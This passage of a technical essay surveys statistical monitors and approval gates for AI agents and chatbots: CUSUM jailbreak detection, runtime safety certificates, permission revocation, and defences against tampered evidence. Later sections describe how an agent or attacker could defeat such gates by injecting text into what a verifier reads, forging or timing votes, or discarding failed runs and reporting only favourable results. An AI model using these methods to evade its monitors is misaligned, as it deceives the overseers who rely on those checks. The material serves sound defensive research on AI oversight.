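A plain CUSUM has only two outcomes, carry on or raise the alarm. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a third outcome between them, in which the monitor analyzes the case further. It monitors conversations in which a user may be leading a chatbot toward harmful content over several turns. After each turn, a small network computes a risk score from the chatbot's internal activations. The CUSUM adds up how far each score exceeds the average for harmless conversations.

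If the total is high but still below the threshold, the monitor simulates eight three-turn continuations of the conversation with messages drawn from past attacks, and eight with harmless messages. A vulnerable conversation should become much riskier with the attack messages than with the harmless ones, so the monitor raises the alarm early if the difference is large enough.

On three benchmarks, the alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the chatbot would have complied, with false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. The next table shows the results on one benchmark when Yan and colleagues removed parts of the system.

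| Version | Attacks caught | Turns of warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 1.11 | 7.9% |
| Without simulation | 75.4% | 0.53 | 10.2% |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 1.49 | 13.8% |
| Simulating attacks only | 86.2% | 1.01 | 25.6% |

CUSUM raises fewer false alarms, but it detects changes more slowly and misses more of them. The simulation improves all three figures by making better use of data the monitor already has. It isn't another check in Wald's sense, because it collects nothing new about the user.

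Yan and colleagues cite Moustakides's theorem in support of CUSUM, but the theorem assumes independent observations, and the turns of a conversation aren't independent. Conversations in the main benchmark also average only about five turns. SafeDream's measured false-alarm rate comes with no guarantee and would be high for everyday use. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1% of the alarms would be genuine.

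### Detecting and repairing failures in agents

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies CUSUM to an agent's steps. A small model, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step's text, the LLM's uncertainty, and details such as which tool the step calls. Large prediction errors add to a separate running total for each of the three, and an alarm goes off when any total crosses a threshold set on healthy runs. Scoring a step takes less than a millisecond.

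Accumulating evidence across steps helped more when the run continued for longer after the problem started. The detector that did this caught 9 percentage points more failures than one with no memory of earlier steps when the run ended within three steps of the problem's start, and 40 points more when at least nine steps remained.

Simple checks did even better than the monitor. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 successful runs. A program that recalculated the agent's totals from its tool results caught 60% of failures. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised this to 96%, and neither check raised a false alarm. On 120 later runs, the combined checks caught 93% of failures, again without a false alarm. These tasks suit such checks because a program can calculate the correct totals.

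Dubey also tested repairing failed runs by restarting the agent from the last step at which it had gathered facts. Rerunning alone fixed 16% of failed runs, and telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%. Supplying the correct values as well fixed only 36%, though with 55 failed runs that difference may be due to chance. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%. The improvement depended on the checks, which triggered the repairs and never interrupted a correct run, whereas a monitor with 17% false alarms would have interrupted some.

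The monitor also depends heavily on the model it was trained with. When it was trained on a Qwen agent and then used on a Llama agent doing the same tasks, it ranked failing and healthy runs no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After it was retrained on the Llama agent, it ranked a failing run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar problem in long dialogues. A CUSUM rule developed on one model caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with a second model and 1 of 18 with a third.

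Switching to a new model is one of the main changes an operator would want to monitor. A detector fitted to the old model will probably raise an alarm after the switch, but the alarm only means that the new model is different. Somebody has to grade the new model's work to find out whether it's worse.

### Testing a safety certificate while it is in use

Control engineers face a related problem with robots. They can sometimes prove that a robot is safe, but the proof relies on a model of the robot and its surroundings that may stop being accurate. Two monitors from October 2026 test the assumptions behind such proofs during operation by betting against them.

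*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a function $B$ that gives every state of the system a nonnegative number. $B$ is a barrier certificate if it is at least 1 in every unsafe state and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of $B$, by the argument behind Ville's inequality. For example, if $B$ is 0.05 in a robot's starting state, the robot has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

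When engineers learn $B$ from data, the expected value may rise in practice. The monitor bets that it does:

$$M_{t+1}=M_t\bigl[1+\lambda_t\,(B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t))\bigr]$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda_t$, depends on recent changes in $B$ and is never large enough to make the wealth negative. If the certificate is valid, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/β and triggers an alarm to at most β.

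That limit applies to each run separately, because the wealth resets to 1 at the start of every run. With a 5% limit, 100 runs could produce five false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm across those runs to 5%, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the 5% among the runs, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000.

They also let the threshold change during a run of at most $T$ steps:

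$$\frac{a^{T-t}}{\beta}$$

When $a$ is above 1, the monitor needs more evidence to raise an alarm early on, so brief disturbances are less likely to trigger it. Setting $a$ below 1 makes the monitor quicker to raise an alarm but loosens the limit on false alarms. In simulations, one such setting raised the limit from 5% to 13.6%, and the highest alarm rate from any starting state with a valid certificate rose from 0.9% to 3.5%.

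Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push. Without the monitor, the arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When an alarm stopped the arm, this fell to 19 runs with an impatient threshold, 40 with a constant one and 65 with a patient one. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence could build up. Stopping the arm didn't help it complete its task, which it did in 6% of the faulty runs, compared with 7% without the monitor.

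An alarm means that the certificate no longer fits, but the system may still be safe. In one simulated system, 47% of runs raised an alarm and none left the safe region.

### When the model itself is uncertain

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that predicts a range of probabilities for the next step instead of a single value. A model learned from limited data is almost never exactly right, so a test of its exact probabilities would eventually reject it for errors that don't matter.

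In one example, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells. The model predicts that each move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, but a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. A bettor can multiply the wealth by 1.1 when a move to the right succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails. Even at the top of the model's range, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bettor can't expect to profit if the model is right. If the agent always moves right in the wind, the bet adds an average of about 0.045 per step to the log of the wealth, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

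A real monitor has to discover which bets work. In a version where the agent chooses left 90% of the time, Kurečka and colleagues compared several designs:

| What the bets depend on | Average steps to an alarm |
|---|---|
| The true wind, known in advance | 130 |
| Position on the line | 350 |
| How probable the model thought each outcome was | 1,200 |
| Each cell and move separately | 2,100 |

The slowest design has to relearn the same wind in every cell. The design that uses only the model's probabilities learns faster but can miss the problem entirely. If the agent moves left and right equally often, its moves succeed 75% of the time overall, as the model predicts at the middle of its range, because the model's errors for left and right moves cancel out. An agent's overall pass rate can similarly hide a change if the agent gets better at one kind of task and worse at another.

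Their own monitor averages the wealth of many bettors, each of whom weights the available features differently. They prove that its log wealth trails that of the best fixed weighting by an amount that grows only logarithmically with time. The designer chooses the features, and in the table this choice makes a sixfold difference.

Few agents that use tools come with a barrier certificate or a model of their next step. SafetyDrift's table of risk levels, described earlier, is one such model, and a monitor of this kind could test whether the table's probabilities still hold after the agent's model or tools change. Because the table came from only a few hundred runs, probability ranges would be more suitable than exact values.

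### Permission that can be revoked

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proposes a monitor that withdraws an agent's permission when its violations exceed an agreed rate. The operator fixes the number of tasks $H$ and a reference rate $p_0$. After $t$ tasks with $K_t$ violations, the monitor calculates

$$M_t=\frac1H\sum_{j=1}^{H}\left(\frac{r_j}{p_0}\right)^{K_t}\left(\frac{1-r_j}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-K_t},\qquad r_j=p_0+j\,\frac{1-p_0}{H+1}$$

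$M_t$ is the average wealth of $H$ bettors, each betting on a different violation rate above $p_0$. The agent stops permanently when $M_t$ reaches 1/β. If the agent's violation rate given its past never exceeds $p_0$, the chance of wrongly stopping it is at most β.

The monitor also limits the damage if the rate does rise. For at least eight tasks, the number of violations above the reference rate, counted up to the stop or the end of the deployment, is never more than

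$$\sqrt{\frac H2\left(\ln\frac H\beta+\frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)}+1$$

which grows roughly as $\sqrt{H\ln H}$. This limit is certain, not merely probable, as long as the record of violations is accurate. It holds however the agent's conduct changes, even in response to the monitor.

To see why, suppose the monitor hasn't stopped the agent yet. The average wealth is then below 1/β, so no bettor has more than $H$/β. One bettor has bet on a rate close to the share of violations observed so far, and the log of that bettor's wealth is at least about $2t(K_t/t-p_0)^2$. The limit on wealth therefore keeps the excess small. The final 1 in the formula allows for the violation that triggers the stop.

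With a reference rate of 10% and β at 5%, the limit is about 23 excess violations in 100 tasks (23%) and about 270 in 10,000 (2.7%). The limit is loose for short deployments. For two robot settings with 100 tasks, Singh calculated that the largest possible expected excess was about 14.

A monitor that bets on only one alternative can miss a smaller but steady excess of violations. With the scores from the start of this section, each violation adds 1.2 to the total and each clean task subtracts 0.3, so the two balance at a violation rate of 20%. An agent that commits violations on 15% of tasks, 50% more than the operator agreed to, lowers the total by about 0.07 per task on average. The monitor would most likely never stop it, and over 10,000 tasks the agent would commit about 500 more violations than the reference rate allows. Singh proves that this excess grows in proportion to the length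 of the deployment. The mixture includes bets on rates near 15% and would typically stop this agent within 1,000 tasks.

Singh tested the mixture in 48 sandboxed deployments of 24 tasks each. Average violations per deployment fell from 12.00 to 3.81, and the monitor revoked permission in 45 of the 48. With a single-alternative monitor, the average was 4.71. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 control deployments, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

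Violations fell partly because the agents did less work, completing only 12.21 of their 24 tasks on average. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. Stopping early therefore explains most of the reduction, and a lower violation rate among the completed tasks explains the rest.

The limit is relative to the reference rate, which may be well above the agent's usual rate. If an agent normally commits violations on 2% of tasks and the reference rate is 10%, it builds up an unused allowance of 80 violations every 1,000 tasks. The bettors also lose money meanwhile, so a later change for the worse takes longer to trigger a stop. CUSUM's floor prevents this delay. An operator could restart Singh's monitor at fixed intervals for a similar effect, but would have to divide β among the intervals to keep the same limit on wrongful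 stops.

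## What survives when someone tampers with the evidence?

Singh's monitor limits an agent's violations however the agent behaves, but only if the record of violations is accurate. The other tests described so far also assume their evidence is accurate. An adversary, who may be the agent itself or someone who plants text for it to read, could try to influence that evidence. The adversary might only react to the results so far, might choose the distribution of each answer within known limits, or might change the evidence the verifier receives.

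### Reacting to the votes so far

Suppose an agent proposes an unsafe action, sees each of the verifier's votes, and rewrites its explanation before the next vote. The chance that the verifier votes "safe" can now depend on everything that has happened so far, but assume it never exceeds 30%.

In the running example, a safe vote multiplies the wealth of a bettor against "unsafe" by 3, and a flag divides it by 7. If $q_n$ is the chance that vote $n$ is safe, given the past, then the expected wealth after that vote is

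$$E[W_n\mid\text{past}]=W_{n-1}\left(3q_n+\frac{1-q_n}{7}\right)=W_{n-1}\,\frac{1+20q_n}{7}$$

This is at most $W_{n-1}$ whenever $q_n$ is at most 0.3. A process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is called a supermartingale. Ville's inequality requires only this property, so the limit on false approvals holds without independence. The limit on false alarms holds for the same reason. On a safe action, the opposing bettor's expected multiplier is $(21-20q_n)/3$, which is at most 1 whenever $q_n$ is at least 0.9.

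The adversary can't do better than keeping the chance at exactly 30%, because a lower chance makes approval less likely whatever the running total is. Wald's test therefore still approves only about 0.6% of unsafe actions. But the limit on $q_n$ has to hold after every possible history, so the guarantee doesn't hold for a verifier that repeats its own mistakes.

Some e-processes lose their validity against this kind of adversary. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) distinguishes e-processes that are valid only while the data-generating process stays fixed from those that remain valid when it changes in response to past data. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the rate of safe votes is either always 20% or always 60%. The test uses two bettors, one against each rate, and reports the lower of their wealths. If the adversary alternates between the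 two rates, about 40% of the votes are safe overall, and both bettors can profit by betting on 40%. The lower wealth would typically reach 100 within about 60 votes, even though each vote came from a rate the null allows. To withstand such switching, a test needs a null that includes the rates in between.

### Choosing from a known range

When verifiers return detailed scores, a single corrupted score could get a payment approved. For example, a score that is 1,000 times as probable for a safe action as for an unsafe one would add 6.9 to the running total, and approval requires only 4.55.

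In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber designed a sequential test for this situation. He replaced each hypothesis with the set of all distributions within a distance ε of the original, where ε is the most that tampering can change the probability of any event. The two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart are called the least favorable pair. The test uses the likelihood ratio between them, which is the original ratio with its extreme values cut off. For given thresholds, the test's error rates are highest when the data come from this pair, so a designer who limits the errors there limits them for every distribution in both sets.

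With yes-or-no votes, if tampering can shift the chance of a safe vote by up to 10 percentage points, the hardest pair to tell apart is an unsafe action with a 40% chance of a safe vote and a safe action with an 80% chance. A safe vote then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2 instead of 3, and a flag divides it by 3 instead of 7. Wald's estimate of the average number of queries for a safe action rises from 5.3 to 12.5. If tampering can shift the chance by 30 points, safe and unsafe actions can both have a 60% chance of a safe vote, and no test can separate them.

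Huber did not explain how to set the thresholds for a chosen error limit. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, rescale the clipped ratio so that it becomes a supermartingale. The usual threshold of 1/α then works, even if the adversary chooses each distortion after seeing the earlier data. The designer still has to know ε in advance. According to *A General Decision Theory for Huber's $\epsilon$-Contamination Model* (2015), no one can estimate the fraction of corrupted data without knowing something about what the corrupted data look like.

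A test built for the worst case wastes evidence when the actual case is easier. Suppose tampering could shift either rate by 20 points, so the designer uses 50% and 70%, but nobody tampers with a safe action that draws safe votes 90% of the time. The worst-case test gains an average of 0.25 in log wealth per vote, while a test designed for the true rate would gain 0.37. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a test that learns the true rate as it goes and approaches the higher figure. With two possible answers, learning reduces the log wealth after $n$ votes by at most $\ln(n+1)$ on average. In this example, that bound guarantees an improvement only after about 30 votes, but the worst-case test needs only about 18 to reach a wealth of 100. The method therefore suits long-running monitors better than a gate that decides after a few votes.

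### What sequential sampling gains against an adversary

*Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who picks the distribution of each observation after seeing all the previous ones. The unsafe hypothesis is a set $\mathcal P$ of distributions, and the safe hypothesis is a set $\mathcal Q$. The sets must not overlap, and each must be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The adversary can choose the probability of each outcome but not the outcome itself, as *Composite Classical and Quantum Channel Discrimination* (2023) points out about this model.

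The test uses the closest pair of distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$. Because the sets are convex, the likelihood ratio for that pair has an average of at most 1 under every distribution in the set the test would reject, so it is again a supermartingale. The divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so each order can give a different closest pair. The test therefore keeps two running totals, one for each decision.

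The results are error exponents. An exponent of $E$ means that the error probability shrinks roughly as $e^{-En}$ when the test uses $n$ observations on average. Modak and colleagues prove that a sequential test can achieve

$$E_{\text{false approval}}=\min_{p\in\mathcal P,\,q\in\mathcal Q}D(q\,\|\,p),\qquad E_{\text{false alarm}}=\min_{p\in\mathcal P,\,q\in\mathcal Q}D(p\,\|\,q)$$

at the same time, whatever the adversary does. A designer can raise one exponent by lowering the other in proportion, but no test can make their product larger.

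For the running verifier, sequential sampling has error exponents of 0.79 for false approvals and 1.03 for false alarms. A test with a fixed number of votes can reach 0.79 for false approvals only if its exponent for false alarms falls to zero. If it balances the two exponents, each is about 0.24. Sequential sampling therefore makes errors shrink at least three times as fast per vote as the balanced test, although this result applies to very small error rates.

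Adapting doesn't help the adversary reduce these exponents, because always using the closest pair is already its best strategy in the limit. *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (Brandão, Harrow and colleagues, 2013) had already shown this for tests with a fixed sample. Sequential tests also keep their advantage when the deadline is slightly flexible, meaning that the test must finish within $n$ observations except with some small probability.

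### Changing what the verifier sees

All these results assume that the adversary stays within limits the designer wrote into the hypotheses. Someone who can change the text a verifier reads may be able to exceed those limits. The verifier in the running example votes "safe" on 30% of unsafe actions, but that rate was measured on ordinary unsafe actions. It could be much higher if an attacker adds misleading text to what the verifier reads. The table shows what happens to the test with limits of 1% and 5%.

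| Safe votes on the unsafe action | Average change in the total per vote | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.03 | 0.6% |
| 50% | −0.42 | 11% |
| 64% | 0 | just over 40% |
| 80% | +0.49 | 88% |
| 90% | +0.79 | 98% |

If the action gets safe votes more than about 64% of the time, each further check moves the total towards approval on average. Requiring stronger evidence by tightening both error limits would then make things worse, because the test would run longer and approve the action more often.

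The attack can push the test past its error limit even if it works on only some actions. If it succeeds on one unsafe action in ten and raises the rate of safe votes on those actions to 90%, the test approves about 10% of all unsafe actions, ten times the limit.

One defense is to design the test for the highest rate of safe votes that an attacker could produce for an unsafe action. If the designer believes that rate cannot exceed 60%, the "unsafe" hypothesis becomes 60% instead of 30%. A safe vote then adds only 0.41 to the total, and a flag subtracts 1.39. Approval takes at least 12 straight safe votes instead of five. Wald's estimate of the average number of checks rises from 5.3 to 18.5 for a safe action and from 2.8 to 9.4 for an unsafe one.

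At the earlier cost of 0.1 each, those 18.5 checks cost 1.85, nearly as much as the expected loss of 2.0 from approving every such payment without checking. Most of this cost comes from checking safe payments, because they are far more common.

The redesigned test also has a tipping point, at about 77%. If an attacker reaches 80%, the test will approve the unsafe action more than half the time. Designing for 80% would take at least 114 checks on average, as calculated earlier. At 90%, the votes on unsafe actions look exactly like those on safe ones, so no number of votes can distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones.

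These figures also assume independent votes, but the verifier would probably receive the same altered text at every query and could vote wrongly every time.

### The margin for rewritten inputs

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out how much stricter a gate must be if an attacker can alter the verifier's input. The attacker knows the threshold and how the verifier scores actions. They can change the input only by a limited amount, for example by inserting a certain number of tokens into a tool's output. The action, its effects and the correct verdict stay the same.

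Let $H$ be the number of steps in a run, and let α be the permitted probability that the gate approves at least one unsafe action during the run. Without an attacker, it's enough to calibrate the threshold so that the verifier misses at most a fraction $\alpha/H$ of unsafe actions at each step. Ray defines the robustness margin $\bar\eta$ as the most by which a permitted rewrite can raise the miss rate, at any threshold. Since this increase can occur at every step, the limit under attack becomes

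$$P(\text{unsafe run})\le\alpha+H\bar\eta$$

To restore the original limit, the designer can calibrate to a miss rate of $\alpha/H-\bar\eta$ on ordinary unsafe actions. This works only if $\bar\eta$ is smaller than $\alpha/H$. For a run of 20 steps and a 5% limit, the permitted miss rate $\alpha/H$ is 0.25% per step. A margin $\bar\eta$ of 0.1 percentage points would lower the target to 0.15%, and a margin of 0.25 points would lower it to zero.

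Ray added one 16-token passage to the text that 11 verifiers read and kept the threshold fixed at 0.5. On 35 unsafe instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the verifiers. For the other three, the change could have been due to chance. Even in a single-step run, a 20-point increase would exceed a 5% limit.

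The experiment may overstate or understate the effect of tampering. The verifiers saw bare instructions, and seeing tool calls with their context might have helped them. A stricter threshold might also have a smaller margin, so Ray doesn't conclude that margin-based calibration is impossible. But Ray chose the passage in advance, and an attacker who searched for the most effective one could do more damage. Testing attacks can only show that the margin is at least a certain size, while the guarantee needs a proven upper limit, which Ray doesn't derive for these verifiers.

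A stricter target also means blocking more acceptable actions. Even without an attack, holding Gemma-2-9B's misses to a 10% target meant blocking about 78% of acceptable instructions. In the extreme case, where an attacker can give unsafe actions any score that acceptable ones receive, the only way to never miss an unsafe action is to block everything.

### Records the attacker can't change

A gate needs some evidence that the attacker can't forge or alter. For a payment, the gate could use the bank's record of who received the money, rather than the agent's report. An operator can use such records to measure the verifier's real error rates, including under attack, and to count violations for a monitor like Singh's.

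Trusted information about where an instruction came from can help too. Ray made 123 pairs of tool calls in which the action and wording were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output. A verifier could only guess which call was unauthorized if it wasn't given the source. When the source was included, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorized call the higher risk score in 97% of pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model did no better than chance.

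This protection assumes that software outside the attacker's control writes the records and labels, and that the harm appears in them soon enough to matter. A bank's record will show that a payment went to the wrong recipient, but not that an agent leaked a document.

### Limiting what one answer can do

Huber's ε limits tampering at every step, so it can't describe an attacker who waits and then forges several votes in a row. A forged safe vote on an unsafe action raises the chance of a safe vote from 30% to 100%. ε would have to be 70 percentage points to allow for this at any step, but the safe and unsafe hypotheses already become indistinguishable at 30.

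Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, count corrupted votes instead. They study public leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes, where attackers can watch the standings and choose when to strike. A bettor bets that one model is better than another, with a cap on each bet so that no single vote can change the wealth too much. If $c$ is the most that one corrupted vote can add to the log of the wealth $W$, the claim withstands

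$$\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(\alpha W)}{c}\right\rfloor$$

corrupted votes, where α is the limit on false claims and the brackets mean rounding down. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, at all times at once, either the claim is true or the attacker has corrupted more votes than this number.

The value of $c$ depends on whether the attacker sees a vote before corrupting it. For the running verifier, a forged safe vote multiplies the wealth by at most 3. An attacker who sees a flag and changes it to a safe vote replaces a factor of 1/7 with a factor of 3, a 21-fold increase. With α at 1%, a gate therefore needs a wealth of 300 instead of 100 to withstand one forged vote, which takes six straight safe votes instead of five. To withstand one altered vote, it needs a wealth of 2,100, which takes seven.

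Khosravi and Huo tested the method by adding simulated attacks to real votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models. When 400 forged votes arrived in one burst, a standard confidence interval certified a false ranking in every replay, and a betting test without the correction did so in 99% of replays. A test with a limit on corruption per step did so in 28%, and their method did so in about 1%. When the attacker altered 100 votes after seeing them, only the version designed for altered votes kept its guarantee. On the original votes, clear leads could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many altered ones.

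This protection assumes that most of the evidence is genuine and that the designer knows whether the attacker can see votes before changing them. One person may control many accounts, so what matters is the number of corrupted votes, not the number of attackers. If a gate repeatedly asks one verifier about the same altered text, the assumption that most of the evidence is genuine fails, because the attack can corrupt every vote at once.

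### Separate sources and hidden choices

A gate can instead consult sources that don't share the altered text. Suppose one verifier reads the agent's explanation and another reads only the bank's records. The gate runs a separate SPRT on each and approves only if both tests approve. If at least one source is intact, the chance of a false approval stays within the 1% limit of the test on that source, because that test would also have to make a mistake. This holds even if the two tests aren't independent.

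False alarms can add up, so each test should be limited to 2.5% to keep the total to 5%. By Wald's estimate, a safe action then needs about 11 queries, fewer than the 18.5 for a single verifier designed for a 60% rate. This assumes the attacker can't compromise both sources, which may not be true of two models that read the same document or learned the same weaknesses in training.

Choosing checks at random can help when an attacker can fool either of two checks but not both at once. Suppose the fooled check votes "safe" on 90% of unsafe actions and the other check does so on 30%. If the gate uses the checks in a known order, the attacker can fool whichever comes next. Unsafe actions then get "safe" votes as often as safe actions do, and the test can't distinguish them. If the gate instead picks a check at random each time, after the attacker has committed to an attack, unsafe actions get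 "safe" votes at an average rate of at most 60%. The test can then distinguish them again, but it needs the 18.5 queries already calculated for that rate.

*Hypothesis Testing for Adversarial Channels* (Modak, Sangwan and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result for a tester who chooses the inputs while an adversary chooses how the system responds. If the tester's choices follow a fixed plan, at least one input must separate the hypotheses by itself. If the choices are random and hidden from the adversary, it's enough that no mixture of the adversary's strategies makes the hypotheses look the same across all inputs. The gate may lose some of this advantage if the part that makes the decision doesn't know which inputs the tester chose.

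The random choice has to stay hidden until the attacker can no longer change the evidence. An agent that can read the gate's logs or predict its random numbers could still prepare for the chosen check. Hiding the choice also doesn't protect against a single piece of text that fools both checks.

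## What if the agent chooses the evidence that decides its approval?

The applicant could be an AI agent seeking approval to act alone, or the company that developed it. Either can mislead a test without forging anything if it can choose which trials to run, when to stop and which results to report.

### Stopping early and hiding results

An anytime-valid test remains valid even if the agent chooses when to end the voting. Its limit on false approvals covers every possible stopping point, so stopping early can only lower an unsafe action's chance of approval.

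Hiding results does defeat the test. In the running example, the SPRT approves about 0.6% of unsafe actions. If the agent can discard failed runs and report only an approval, its chance of getting an unsafe action approved rises to about 6% with ten runs and 44% with a hundred. Hiding individual votes works faster. The verifier votes "safe" on 30% of unsafe actions, so an agent that reports only safe votes gets the five it needs after an average of about 17 queries.

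A developer can do the same with whole models. About 4,600 tasks in a row without harm rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, with a 1% chance of error. If a developer privately tests 20 versions that all do harm at that rate, there is an 18% chance that at least one passes.

The gate can guard against selective reporting if it has a count of all the results. If it receives five safe votes but the agent made 17 queries, it can treat the other 12 as flags and block the action. Similarly, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) state in *Research and the Approval Process* that a drug company's private results do no harm if the company can prove the results it discloses and the regulator can see how long the research lasted. A gate that sends every query itself meets these conditions unless the agent can rehearse on its own copy of the verifier.

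### When a bad product is worth submitting

Applicants who must disclose everything still decide whether to apply. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) study a regulator and a company that knows more about its own product than the regulator does. Economists call the regulator the principal and the company the agent, whether or not AI is involved.

A company that knows its product is bad will still apply if the chance of false approval times the reward exceeds the cost of the trial. If approval is worth $R$ and the trial costs $C$, the test deters bad applicants only if

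$$\alpha\le\frac{C}{R}$$

If applicants pay 3 for a chance at a reward of 100, the false approval rate can be at most 3% if bad products are to be unprofitable to submit. At the conventional 5%, the average reward for a bad product is 5, so applicants have an incentive to submit one. They would lose 2 on average if the rate were 1%.

A test's error rate doesn't limit how many bad products are submitted. If a test wrongly approves 5% of bad products, and 1,000 bad products and ten good ones are submitted, it will approve about 50 bad ones, so over 80% of the products it approves will be bad.

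Penalties can help. If a falsely approved product later costs the company an average of 40 in fines and lost business, false approval is worth only 60, and the 5% test no longer attracts bad applicants. A stricter threshold also works, but it can deter companies with good products. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Chen, Hossain and Chen, 2025) studies how a regulator should balance the two errors when the threshold affects who applies.

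### Rewards that grow with the evidence

A regulator can remove the incentive to submit a bad product by making the reward equal to the cost of the trial times an e-value. Because an e-value averages at most 1 when the product is bad, an applicant with a bad product gets back, on average, at most what it paid. Bates and colleagues show that any contract that deters all such applicants must have this form.

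Suppose an applicant in the running example pays 3 for three votes and receives 3 times the bettor's final wealth. If all three votes are safe, the reward is 81. The average reward is 3 for an unsafe action and about 60 for a safe one. The reward could be a license to earn a limited profit for a drug company, or the kind of spending limit described earlier for an AI agent.

This assumes that applicants care only about their average reward. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) extends the theory to applicants who also care about risk. Applicants who dislike risk are easier to deter. A company that could go bankrupt and leave its losses to others might apply even when the average applicant loses money.

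Applicants may also exaggerate. The regulator could let the company choose the size of the bet by stating how well its product works, but *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that a reward based on the likelihood ratio encourages inflated claims. Suppose the trial gives one measurement, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the true effect is 0.5. An honest claim earns 1.28 times the cost on average, while a claim of 2 earns 2.72 times the cost. The exaggerated claim loses money 69% of the time, but its wins are large enough to make up for the losses.

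Ramdas constructs other e-values that make the truth the company's most profitable claim. They require the company to make its claim before an experiment that the regulator can verify. Ramdas considers manipulated data "arguably impossible to handle".

### Contracts that last for many trials

In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) let the applicant run one trial after another and stop at any time. If the regulator pays only once, at the end, making the reward divided by the entry fee an e-process is necessary and sufficient to keep a bad applicant from profiting under any stopping rule.

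Paying along the way is harder, because the regulator can't take money back if the evidence weakens. Suppose the entry fee is 3 and the regulator pays 30 when the wealth first reaches 10, then another 270 when it reaches 100. A bad applicant has up to a 10% chance of the first payment and a 1% chance of the second, so it could receive up to 5.7 on average. To prevent this, payments $r_j$ at wealth levels $a_j$ must satisfy

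$$\sum_j\frac{r_j}{a_j}\le C$$

With the same fee, the regulator could pay 15 at the first level and 150 at the second.

Chugg and colleagues also calculate how applicants should bet. In simulations where rewards lost 0.5% of their value with each trial, the bet that makes evidence grow fastest earned at least 98% as much as the best strategy. When rewards lost 10% per trial and most of the budget went to the highest milestone, that bet earned only 63% as much as the best strategy. Impatient applicants did better with larger, riskier bets. The contract deters bad applicants however they bet, but an impatient applicant with a good product may choose bets that produce evidence less reliably.

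In these contracts, the applicant may know whether its product works. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* considers a case where neither the company nor the regulator is sure. The company pays for trials in batches and can quit after any batch, so it may abandon a good product after some unlucky results. To encourage it to continue, the regulator offers to refund part of the cost if the product is approved.

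A larger refund that doesn't change the company's plan of trials only costs the regulator more, so the best refund is either zero or just large enough to change the plan. In simulations based on antibiotic development, the protocol increased social utility (the benefit of approved products minus the refunds) by more than 35% compared with standard trials.

Giving the refund only on approval also preserves most of the deterrence. In the earlier example, refunding half the cost on approval raises the reward from 100 to 101.5 and lowers the highest safe error rate from 3% to 2.96%. Refunding half the cost of every trial would lower it to 1.5%.

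### Approval as persuasion

Henry and Ottaviani split Wald's problem between a company that pays for research and a regulator that decides on approval. The company benefits from approval whether or not the product is good, so it collects evidence only to persuade the regulator. It stops as soon as the regulator is willing to approve, or when approval becomes too unlikely to justify the cost of more research.

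In the running example, a false approval carries a loss of 100 and a false alarm a loss of 5, so a gate that has to decide immediately approves if the chance of harm is below about 4.8%. Suppose 20% of actions are unsafe, and an agent can collect as much evidence as it wants, in small amounts, before making its one request. It will continue until the chance of harm falls to 4.8% or the evidence shows that the action is unsafe. The gate then approves every safe action and 20% of unsafe ones. Its average loss is 4 per action, the same as if it blocked everything, so only the agent benefits from the evidence.

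If the regulator can ask for more evidence, it will demand more than it needs to break even, because the company pays for the research. But approval is then harder to reach, so the company gives up sooner. The regulator does better by committing in advance to a somewhat lower standard, which encourages the company to continue after bad results. Both sides gain from the commitment, which is an argument for publishing a gate's thresholds and sticking to them.

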